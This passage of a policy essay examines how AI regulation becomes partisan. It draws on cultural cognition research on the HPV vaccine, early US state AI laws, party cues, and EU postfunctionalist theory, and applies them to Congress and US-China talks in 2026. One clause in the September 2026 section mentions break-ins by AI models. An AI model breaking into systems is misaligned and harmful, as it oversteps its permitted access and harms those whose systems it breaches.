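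Merck could have waited. Regulators approved the vaccine for boys only three years later, in 2009, and religious groups had promised not to oppose approval if no law made vaccination compulsory. Merck may have hurried because a rival company was developing an HPV vaccine. In 2015 Rhode Island made the HPV vaccine compulsory for school by administrative action.

Two vaccines are too few to prove that the route decided the outcome. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, and its vaccine was never only for girls. Rhode Island is a liberal state, so it is a weak test of whether the administrative route would have worked in Texas. That route also depends on politicians leaving experts alone, and in 2025 the health secretary dismissed the federal government's vaccine advisers.

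Still, the comparison suggests a benefit of delegation that Majone doesn't list. When an agency can update a technical rule without a new vote, the parties have fewer occasions to take opposite sides on it. California's yearly review of which models count as frontier is closer to the hepatitis B route than a new bill each year would be. But most people hear about frontier models from companies, journalists and politicians, so they have no trusted professional like the family paediatrician to turn to once the parties disagree.

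### An experiment on the HPV vaccine

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested the psychology behind this account on 1,538 American adults. According to their theory, cultural cognition, people form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society.

Kahan and colleagues measured each person's values on two scales. The egalitarian to hierarchical scale measured whether they thought things like gender and class should affect people's roles and rights. The communitarian to individualist scale measured how far they thought people should look after themselves without help or interference. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to see the most danger in vaccinating all girls, because it seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms and took a decision away from families. They expected egalitarian communitarians to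 see the least.

One group answered questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. A second group first read one argument for universal vaccination and one against. A third read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of an invented expert and a list of his books. Titles such as *The War on American Manhood* made the experts' values obvious. The researchers matched experts to arguments at random, so a traditionalist sometimes defended the vaccine.

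They treated the two scales as a map and measured how far each reader was from each expert:

distance = √[(difference in hierarchy)² + (difference in individualism)²]

affinity = distance from the vaccine's supporter − distance from its opponent

Suppose a reader scores 3 on both the hierarchy and individualism scales. The opponent scores 3.5 on hierarchy and 3 on individualism, so he is 0.5 away from the reader. The supporter scores 1.5 and 2, so he is about 1.8 away. The reader's values are much closer to the opponent's, and the difference between the two distances, 1.3, is the reader's affinity. In the study, each point of affinity raised a reader's perception of risk by 0.19 on a four-point scale, so this reader's would rise by about 0.25. If the experts swapped arguments, it would fall by about 0.25 instead.

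The table gives the study's estimates of perceived risk for the two groups that the researchers expected to differ most.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts whose values were equally close to the reader's | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
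| Each argument from the unexpected side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Balanced information widened the gap between the groups. The gap was widest when each group saw its own kind of expert make the argument the group was already inclined to accept. When the experts made the opposite arguments, the gap became too small to distinguish from zero.

Kahan and colleagues preferred debates with people of varied values on both sides. They did not recommend hiring unexpected messengers, because people who suspect manipulation may trust the message less. Perry had looked like an unexpected messenger until the news about Merck's money came out. For AI, this suggests that a safety bill would do better with real supporters in both parties than with a campaign that recruited one famous conservative.

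### Is it identity or prior belief?

The main criticism of cultural cognition is that ordinary prior beliefs may explain what looks like loyalty to a group. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this argument in 2020 about research on politically motivated reasoning in general. A person who distrusts drug companies has a reason to doubt a new vaccine, even if none of his friends will learn his opinion. People with similar values often have similar prior beliefs, so researchers can't easily separate the two explanations by comparing groups in an experiment.

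Random assignment of the experts partly addresses this, because the same argument had a different effect depending on which man made it. But readers might reasonably trust someone who shares their values to be a better judge of what should worry them, even if they have no wish to prove their loyalty.

The data also have weaknesses. Values and exposure to arguments together explained 17% of the variation in perceived risk in the first part of the experiment, and values and affinity explained 7% in the second. Critics of earlier cultural theories of risk had already complained that values explained little. Neither scale alone significantly changed how people reacted to the arguments, although the two together did. The researchers ran the part with named experts four months after the rest, so news about the vaccine could explain some of the difference.

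The estimates also show both groups becoming more worried after reading unattributed arguments, hierarchical individualists by 0.71 points and egalitarian communitarians by 0.30. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has likewise found in many experiments that people on different sides usually change their views in the same direction when they read the same evidence.

If prior beliefs cause most of the disagreement, good evidence should slowly reduce it, but if group loyalty does, a regulator has to worry more about who presents the evidence. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that the messenger matters, but weaker evidence that facts only drive people apart.

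### Four early cases in the states

American states began regulating AI before the parties had clear positions on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used this early period to study what makes a new issue partisan. They surveyed state legislators around the start of 2022 and used votes, hearings and speeches to follow four cases of AI regulation that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

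They looked for four partisan triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue ends up in. The table divides the Illinois case into its two stages.

| Law | Main problem in the debate | Requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Secrecy, after sponsors stopped emphasising racial bias | Public access to information about the software | Unanimous |
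| Illinois, 2019, AI review of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021, amendment to the hiring law | Racial bias | Some employers must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report results | Party line |
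| Colorado, 2022, facial recognition | Several, including accuracy and bias | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Redefining the problem can save a bill, as it did in Idaho. Supporters of a bill on software used in bail decisions first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Some opponents denied that it was biased, and others thought the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then talked mainly about the "black box", software whose workings nobody outside the company could inspect. The requirement on bias was dropped, and the bill passed unanimously.

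The director of the American Bail Coalition also helped to draft Idaho's bill. The coalition represents companies that insure bail, and they would lose business if courts used software to release more people before trial. A Republican legislator could therefore support both regulation and an established industry with the same vote.

In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or wanted large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. When the legislature debated a facial recognition bill a year later, six academics supported it and two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for the facial recognition bill.

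Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. A simpler explanation is that conservatives often find limits on government easier to accept than limits on private companies, and the facial recognition law restricted the government while the insurance law restricted companies. The cases differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

Jacobson and colleagues call the strategy behind the successful bills "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is a field such as education or criminal justice, with its own experts, interest groups and habitual arguments. AI touches many fields, so a bill's supporters can choose the one where it will meet the least partisan conflict. In Colorado, supporters combined policing, where the parties had fixed positions, with schools. In Idaho, they presented the bill as being about government use of AI, and a story about an algorithm that had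 affected people's Medicaid benefits helped win over sceptics.

The strategy made laws easier to adopt, but often by making them less strict. Idaho gave up its test for bias, and Illinois began with little more than notice and consent. Some Democrats may have seen these laws as a first step, and some Republicans as a way to avoid stronger ones. Jacobson and colleagues call this agreement "pseudo-consensus" because it can end as soon as someone proposes the next step, as began to happen in Illinois.

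### What the legislators thought

The survey found the same mix of agreement and division. Of the legislators who replied, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Similar shares of each party supported making companies assess the risks of some AI products, although only 45% of legislators did overall.

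The parties differed over who should regulate AI. 67% of Democrats chose formal government rules, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support giving the government more AI expertise and capacity. This is a serious problem for expert-led regulation because a testing body needs both. Both parties ranked academics second among the seven groups worth hearing on AI's social and ethical effects.

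These results come from only 129 legislators in 44 states, about 2% of the 7,355 invited. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of respondents but 54% of all state legislators. No one replied from California, which later passed one of the most important frontier AI laws.

The finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that the parties agree, because the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With a sample that small, a gap between the parties would usually have to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. The survey may have missed smaller disagreements that could still decide a close vote.

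The period matters even more, because the study ends in 2022 and legislators answered before ChatGPT existed. The study also covers only laws that passed, none of which concerned catastrophic risk, so it leaves out bills that partisanship may have killed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that party already predicted local officials' support for AI regulation. The partisan gap did not change significantly between the two years, so ChatGPT's arrival did not immediately make these officials more partisan.

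### What voters expect AI to do to the economy

Party leaders persuade supporters more easily when their message fits what those supporters already believe. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians on their beliefs about AI's economic effects. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then answered eight questions predicting how a company's adoption of such a tool would affect its profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers' skills, wages, inequality and jobs.

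The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Two people might both expect higher profits, for example, but only one of them might also expect lower wages and worse products. The analysis produced four groups:

- Substituters (37.5%) expected AI to replace workers' skills, cut wages and hiring, and give customers worse products at higher prices, while companies profited.
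- Complementers (33.5%) expected it to improve workers' skills and product quality, although many also expected higher prices and less hiring.
- Uncertains (17%) mostly answered that they did not know.
- Skeptics (12%) expected AI to make little difference.

People then chose up to three policies from a list of ten. All groups strongly supported regulating AI and retraining workers. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing or regulating AI and reducing immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining and, surprisingly, trade restrictions.

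American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadian Substituters were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party. This difference suggests that fear about jobs does not by itself lead voters to a particular party. Parties' histories and the cues they give probably matter too.

Since the survey, Republican leaders have allied themselves with AI companies, while many of their voters expect those companies to automate their jobs. Borwein and colleagues suggest that the party could direct these voters' anger over lost jobs at immigration, much as populist parties blamed trade and migration for jobs lost to earlier automation. That would distract from AI safety more than directly threaten it.

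The survey measured economic fears, not fears of catastrophe, and YouGov drew the sample from volunteers. It asked about votes cast three years earlier in the United States and two years earlier in Canada, and it cannot show whether beliefs about AI affected anyone's vote. Opinions may have changed since 2023, and *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) announced a two-year study to track them. A related experiment took place before the parties' leaders had sent many of their clearest signals. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) reported that people in that experiment, especially Democrats, generally accepted AI at least as readily as moving work abroad.

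### Republican cues since 2025

Republican opposition to AI safety rules began with opposition to Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but it also dealt with discrimination and civil rights. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. When Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, the reporting requirement ended too, although the safety tests had little to do with race or gender.

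In 2025 Republicans rejected the word "safety" more completely than the work it described. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Commerce Department later removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. In July the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in which it treated heavy regulation as an obstacle to staying ahead of China. But in the same plan it directed the renamed body to test frontier models for risks to national security.

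Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day the plan came out. It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a threat to reliable AI. The order applied to government purchases and did not directly affect rules meant to prevent catastrophes. But it gave Republicans a reason to see efforts to control a model's behaviour as left-wing politics. In December, the order against state AI laws argued similarly that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

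In February 2026, during the dispute over military uses of Claude, Trump used the same language about a developer, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Anthropic also funds campaigns for stricter AI laws, so a Republican voter who accepts this description has a reason to distrust those laws without reading them.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics talked with a language model. Some first read a warning that such models had a political slant. People who thought the model was biased were harder to persuade. If voters come to see a testing institute as belonging to the other party, its findings could also be less persuasive, however good its tests are.

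### Democrats and the populist right

Progressive Democrats have mostly attacked the people who own AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that billionaires will use it to replace workers and take even more power. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a pause on building data centres. Their argument is about inequality, an old Democratic theme, so Democratic voters can adopt it without learning anything about frontier models. The argument may also make AI safety rules look like part of a left-wing campaign against wealth.

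ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, of using an exaggerated claim about job losses and measuring how far it moved voters towards Democratic candidates. ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies, so its description of the survey as "optimizing disinformation" deserves some caution. But parties often choose messages by how many votes each one wins, and a message chosen that way may not describe the risk accurately.

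The populist right has attacked AI companies almost as fiercely. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, opposes the administration's alliance with them. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican and one of the best-known conservatives in the Senate, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release. This would be stricter than California's law.

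Conservative institutions disagree as well. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which had publicly warned against preemption, polled five Republican-leaning states, Michigan and the whole country. It found that most people wanted strong rules and penalties for AI companies that caused harm. City Journal, a conservative magazine, instead called for "a new, pro-AI majority" and warned that America could waste its lead. A Republican voter who looks to conservatives for guidance can therefore find respectable support for either position.

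The division exists within both parties, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out in February. It contrasted Sanders with Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who was friendlier to AI, and Bannon with Trump and most Republicans in Congress.

### Is AI sorting by party?

So far, Democrats and Republicans agree about the dangers of AI more than they disagree. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Annenberg's two surveys also show no sign of a rapid split. In the earlier one, reported by ScienceBlog, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap was 24 points in that survey and 22 points by summer.

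Using AI has not become a marker of party identity either. *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education. If party identity drove AI use, we would expect Democrats and Republicans with the same education to differ.

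Partisan sorting has gone further on who should control AI. A voter can want AI companies to pass safety tests and still oppose the agency that would run the tests. The parties disagree about international coordination and about which governments to trust, and Republican leaders in Washington have mostly supported preemption. The 31-point partisan gap among state legislators on government expertise suggests that some of this disagreement predates the party cues of 2025.

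Supporters of AI safety rules can affect how partisan the issue becomes. Judging by the evidence from the states, a bill limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would probably divide the parties less than one that also covered racial discrimination in hiring. Discrimination may deserve its own law, but combining the two in one bill would make the safety rules easier to repeal along with the rest, as happened with Biden's order. A narrow bill could still become partisan if it created a large new agency.

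Sanders and Bannon make it hard for voters to tell which party is against AI, but the next presidential campaign may change that, because a nominee can make a party's position much clearer. If Democrats nominate an opponent of the AI industry in 2028 and Republicans nominate one of its allies, voters will have a simple choice between the parties, which they have lacked so far. If both nominees promise to test frontier models, or both promise to leave them unregulated, party loyalty will give voters little reason to divide over the issue.

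Pollsters could look for early signs among people who follow AI most closely. Kahan and Landrum note that people who understand science best are often the most divided on issues tied to group identity. If attentive Republicans and Democrats began to disagree about whether a model had failed a safety test, while everyone else still agreed, party leaders' cues would probably be starting to influence opinion.

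## How mass disagreement narrows what legislatures and states can agree

A safety law needs the agreement of politicians who answer to different voters, so party divisions matter a great deal. In the United States, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress and normally be signed by the president. An international rule needs agreement between governments that may distrust each other. The best-known theory of how public dispute affects such agreements, which comes from research on the European Union, predicts that it makes them harder to reach.

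### From permissive consensus to constraining dissensus

For the first few decades of European integration, leaders could negotiate treaties with little fear of their voters, because the public paid little attention and let elites decide. Scholars call this a permissive consensus. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (Hooghe and Marks, 2009) argued that a constraining dissensus had replaced it, in which public disagreement limits what leaders can agree to.

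Their theory starts with how people choose which level of government should hold a power. People consider efficiency, since a European body may solve a problem better than a national one, and distribution, meaning who gains and who loses. They also consider identity, meaning whether the body belongs to what they regard as their own community. A shared European asylum office might process claims faster and relieve Greece and Italy of a heavy burden. A voter who feels only Hungarian could still reject it, because foreigners would be deciding who may live in Hungary.

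*Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) argues that identity can override the efficiency and economic interests that older theories concentrated on. First, a problem outgrows the bodies that are supposed to handle it, which creates pressure for a new arrangement. The issue then either stays among ministers, officials and interest groups or enters mass politics through elections, referendums and party contests. If it enters mass politics, parties can mobilise national identity against the arrangement, and governments start to bargain with those parties in mind.

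This can happen without the public turning against integration. Jones (2019) points out in *Two Models for the Politicization of European Integration* that the original argument assumes voters were always more sceptical than their leaders, but leaders now had to take their views into account. A party also has to take up the issue, which it does when it expects to gain votes.

Domestic opposition can narrow the range of agreements open to two governments even when neither has changed its mind about what would work. Suppose they are deciding how much power to give a joint regulator, on a scale from 0 to 10. One would accept anything from 3 to 8 and the other anything from 5 to 9, so they could settle anywhere from 5 to 8. Then an opposition party in the first country promises to fight any regulator stronger than 5. The governments can now agree only on 5, and if the party's limit were 4, they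 could not agree at all.

In *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?*, Hooghe and Marks (2019) repeat four conditions from their original article under which identity matters: the economic effects of an issue are hard to see, its effects on the community are easy to see, the debate is public, and mass organisations, not specialised interest groups, conduct it. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would probably meet all four conditions, while a technical standard for testing AI models would meet few of them.

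### The French and Dutch votes of 2005

In October 2004 the leaders of all 25 EU countries signed a treaty to give the EU a constitution. It would have simplified voting among governments and created a president and a foreign minister. Every country had to ratify it, and several chose to hold referendums.

In February 2005 France's parliament voted 730 to 66 to change the French constitution so that the EU's proposed constitutional treaty could take effect. On 29 May, 55% of French voters rejected the treaty. On 1 June, 62% of Dutch voters also rejected it, although parties holding more than four-fifths of the seats in the Dutch lower house had supported it. Both countries had helped to found what became the EU, and their votes stopped the treaty from taking effect.

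The gap between parliaments and voters fits Hooghe and Marks's theory, but the voters' reasons fit it less well. In surveys for the European Commission after the votes, French opponents most often cited jobs and the economy. Many were on the left and thought the treaty too favourable to free markets. Dutch opponents most often cited a lack of information, followed by the loss of national sovereignty. Identity mattered, but a referendum also adds together the No votes cast for every other reason.

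Leaders then dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on an EU flag and anthem, and put most of the treaty's remaining content into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009. This time the French and Dutch parliaments ratified it without a referendum. Only Ireland held one, and its voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009. Public opposition had delayed the reforms by several years and removed the symbols, but changed much less of the substance.

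### Does politicisation change policy?

Andrew Moravcsik thinks this is the usual pattern. In his theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, each government first works out the mostly economic demands of powerful groups at home. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they set up common institutions to hold one another to the agreement. According to Hooghe and Marks, Moravcsik argues that popular opposition has had "little effect", because populists rarely win and soon moderate their opposition to the EU when they do. Governments may denounce Brussels in public while keeping the policies that benefit them.

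Governments can also agree despite an angry minority. Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences power and institutions*, notes that ministers rarely outvote a reluctant country, even where the treaties allow it. They look for a compromise or let the country opt out, and most newer policies let countries take part to different degrees.

Hooghe and Marks reply that governments lost 11 of the 22 referendums on European reform over 25 years. By 2018 populist nationalist parties had at least 10% of the vote in 15 of the 28 member states. Over the previous decade they had entered, supported or brought down governments in eight countries. These figures show that politicisation changed elections and ratification. Moravcsik could accept that and still doubt that it changed much policy.

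Brexit is a harder case for Moravcsik. He expected Britain either to reverse course or to leave in name while keeping its policies as close as possible to the old ones. Instead, Britain left the EU's single market and customs union at the end of 2020, at considerable economic cost. But Hooghe and Marks did not predict this either. They say their theory anticipated the tensions that could lead to Brexit, not the event, and a prediction of tensions is much harder to disprove than a prediction of an outcome. They also describe all the main schools of integration theory as resisting "decisive falsification".

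Hanspeter Kriesi, who wrote one of the first replies to the 2009 article, later raised a different doubt with Edgar Grande. They found that the euro crisis was highly visible but that heads of government and ministers still dominated the debate, as Schuette (2019) reports in *Comparing the Politicisation of EU Integration during the Euro and Schengen Crises*. An issue can therefore get heavy news coverage while executives keep control of it. However, their data ended in 2012 and left out the debtor countries, where polarisation was probably greatest.

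Jones questions the cause of the opposition. In an account he draws from Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair, mainstream parties agreed about Europe and moved decisions to bodies that voters could not remove. People who disliked a policy had no ordinary way to oppose it, so they attacked the EU itself. Jones found signs of both this anger at the establishment and national identity in Italy, and judged the anger more important. If he is right, delegating AI safety to experts could help create the backlash it is meant to avoid, even among people with no strong views on AI.

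### Why the euro crisis ended in agreement and the refugee crisis did not

Two European crises offer a test of how much politicisation explains. In the euro crisis, which began around the end of 2009, Greece and several other countries could no longer borrow at affordable rates, and the common currency nearly broke up. In the Schengen crisis of 2015, about 1.3 million people sought asylum in the EU, straining the agreement that lets people cross most of its internal borders without checks.

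The euro and Schengen crises both dominated public debate and helped Eurosceptic parties, according to Schimmelfennig's *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*. Politicisation alone did not decide the outcomes, because governments cooperated far more in the euro crisis. They created a permanent rescue fund, put large banks under a common supervisor and accepted closer control of their budgets. In the Schengen crisis, they agreed to move up to 160,000 refugees out of the most affected countries, but had moved only an eighth of that number by June 2017, three months before the scheme ended. Several governments also brought back border checks.

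| | Euro crisis | Schengen crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of a breakdown | 20–50% of a country's annual output in the first year | At most 0.2% of annual output each year |
| Could a country cope alone? | No | Often, by closing its border |
| EU body able to act by itself | European Central Bank | None with comparable powers |
| Main public argument | What members owe one another | Who belongs in the community |

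Schimmelfennig gives most weight to the cost of a breakdown. In 2011 the bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weaker country 40–50% of its annual output in the first year and a strong one such as Germany 20–25%. Even the most pessimistic studies put the cost of losing Schengen at about a hundredth of that. Indebted governments also had no way to shield themselves from the bond markets, while small countries on the refugees' route could protect themselves by building fences.

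A simplified version of this argument treats a government as willing to agree when:

cost of no deal > cost of the deal + political cost at home

Equally strong public anger can block one agreement and not another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government would accept losing up to 3% of output to avoid its voters' anger over a deal. If a euro rescue costs 2% of output and a breakup costs 20%, the government signs, because 20% is more than the rescue and the anger combined (2% + 3% = 5%). If relocating refugees costs 0.1% and losing Schengen costs 0.2%, it would sign without public anger. With the same anger as in the euro case, it refuses, because 0.2% is less than the relocation and the anger combined (0.1% + 3% = 3.1%). Schimmelfennig thinks some countries off the migration routes would have refused even without public anger, because they had nothing to gain.

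The European Central Bank also helped, since it was independent and had its own resources, and so could act without a new vote in every capital. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, which calmed the markets more than the governments' rescue fund had.

Börzel and Risse (2017), in *From the euro to the Schengen crises*, argue that existing theories could not fully explain the contrast between the two crises. They explain it by what people argued about. The euro debate was mainly about what kind of community Europe should be and how much solidarity its members owed one another, whereas the refugee debate was about who belonged, which made compromise look like a betrayal of the nation. In *European Integration and the War in Ukraine*, Börzel (2023) applies this explanation to a later crisis. Schuette adds that governments kept Eurosceptic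 parties at the margins during the euro crisis, but such parties were in office in several important states during the Schengen crisis.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the framing explanation. By the summer of 2023, EU member states had unanimously agreed on 11 packages of sanctions against Russia and provided almost €75 billion in support for Ukraine. Börzel doubts that economic pressure can explain this unity, since many of them depended on Russian energy. But they did not give the EU new powers, although they had done so in the euro crisis, so a shared sense of purpose seems to lead more readily to joint action than to stronger institutions.

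The hundredfold gap in cost probably explains most of the difference between the euro and Schengen crises, leaving little for framing to explain. Politicisation seems to have had more influence on the form of the euro agreement. Hooghe and Marks point out that governments facing hostile voters ruled out a common budget, delayed at great expense and treated the crisis as a regulatory matter for unelected bodies. Public dispute therefore gave experts more power, at least for a while. JEPP Online's *From the euro to the Schengen crises*, which summarises an article by Börzel and Risse, reports their conclusion that taking the euro crisis out of politics eventually led to more politicisation, when the refugees arrived.

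### Congress in September 2026

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes how far apart American politicians were on AI by mid-September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models. On 13 September President Trump dismissed the new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces" and said "Whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but he warned against rushing and first wanted the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet.

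At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Their proposal would also pause advanced AI development and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Other Democrats preferred a select committee with the power to demand evidence, or federal safety reviews of new models. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, worked on a narrower bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

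The Klobuchar and Thune plan was closest to what voters told pollsters they wanted, since far more of them supported independent safety standards than a halt to development. It also had a sponsor in each party. But a duty to test and report leaves open the hardest question, which is what happens when a model fails the test. A bill that let an agency block a release would lose some of the Republicans whom the narrower plan might attract.

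Basu thought that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026 and would probably remain so until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress. Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Where Europe is a poor guide

Postfunctionalism seems to fit this deadlock, except that the public and its leaders have the opposite preferences. In the EU, leaders wanted more common rules than their voters did, so involving voters reduced what leaders could agree to. In American AI policy, most voters in both parties wanted more regulation than Congress had passed, so greater public involvement could make agreement easier. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, a swing state, said in September that "we must slow down development". Rogers had more reason to say so than Trump, because he had to win over undecided voters and Trump could not run again.

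National identity is also less likely to obstruct a federal AI law than a European treaty, because the law would come from a government Americans already share, while a treaty brings in rules from outside the nation. The nearest American equivalent is the question of preemption, which is whether the federal government or the states should hold the power. But few Americans identify with their state in the way that many Europeans identify with their nation. State officials and organised groups led the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and there was no mass movement to defend the states against the federal government. Party identity is the more likely obstacle, though it had not yet divided voters over basic safety rules.

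The United States also has no national referendums in which voters could block a law that Congress and the president have agreed on. Because the president can veto a bill even when most voters want it, Trump's opinion has more influence over federal AI law than any single European leader's normally has over an ordinary EU law, which governments can usually pass by majority vote.

Failure to agree also has different consequences for AI regulation than for European treaties. When European governments cannot agree on a new treaty, the old one stays in force and still covers most of what it did before. If Congress does nothing for two years, developers will have released much more capable models. State laws fill some of the gap, so their survival matters more the longer Congress is deadlocked.

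### A new Congress with the same president

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. The morning after the election, with votes still being counted, Hashim thought they might win 56 of the 100 Senate seats and up to 261 of the 435 House seats. The table uses those numbers and assumes that every member votes and all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
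|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate indefinitely. Hashim thought Democrats could find the four Republicans they needed, since the defeat would encourage some to break with Trump. On this view, Congress would probably pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027. It would set tough safety standards, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act, an existing House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

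Such a bill would still go to Trump to sign or veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Hashim gives several reasons Trump might sign it. Trump dislikes losing and could replace the advisers who recommended a hands-off policy. AI companies might soften their opposition to avoid angering the new Congress or a Democratic president after 2028. Public concern might also keep growing.

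The forecasts by Hashim and Basu disagree mainly about the president. Basu wrote before the election but allowed for a Democratic victory, so the result alone does not refute the forecast. Hashim's argument also depends on Democrats agreeing, and in September they were divided on whether to regulate advanced AI or stop it. A large majority makes it easier for Democrats to ignore Republicans when passing a bill, but overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, and they will be harder to find if the bill is stricter.

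In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto with the support of many Republicans. The bill authorised military spending, and few members wanted to be responsible for its failure. Supporters of AI testing could attach a narrow rule to a similar bill, but a licensing system for frontier models would be much harder to pass that way.

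By early December, there had been little chance to test either forecast, because the new Congress does not meet until January. A law that requires testing and reporting looks more likely in 2027 than one that requires approval before release. Another serious incident could change that by making a veto politically riskier for Trump.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump was more willing to discuss limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, than with Congress. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account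 that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Without a text, neither government has to explain its concessions to its public, but neither can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

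These statements do not contradict postfunctionalism, because they required nothing of voters or legislators. Moravcsik's distinction between two kinds of cooperation is more useful here. Some problems require only coordination, such as sharing information, and governments gain little by cheating. In others, each side can gain by breaking the rules while its rival keeps them, so an agreement needs monitoring and enforcement. A channel for reporting incidents is mostly a coordination problem, whereas a limit on how powerful a model either country may train would strongly tempt both to cheat.

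Enforcing such a limit would probably require inspections, so the theory would apply to it better than to a domestic testing law. American voters were already divided along party lines on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. An opponent could describe inspection as letting a rival into the country's most valuable laboratories, which voters would grasp more easily than any benefit. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but a successor could easily abandon it. A Republican president might have an advantage, because most of the voters who object to coordination are Republicans and might accept an agreement from Trump that they would reject from a Democrat.

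Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so no rival party can defeat them by campaigning against a deal. They still have reasons to avoid looking weak to nationalists at home, but the pressure is less direct. This imbalance does not necessarily help China. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who is unable to make certain concessions can sometimes get better terms, because the other side knows those concessions are impossible. For example, an American president could truthfully tell Xi that the Senate would never accept a treaty without inspections.

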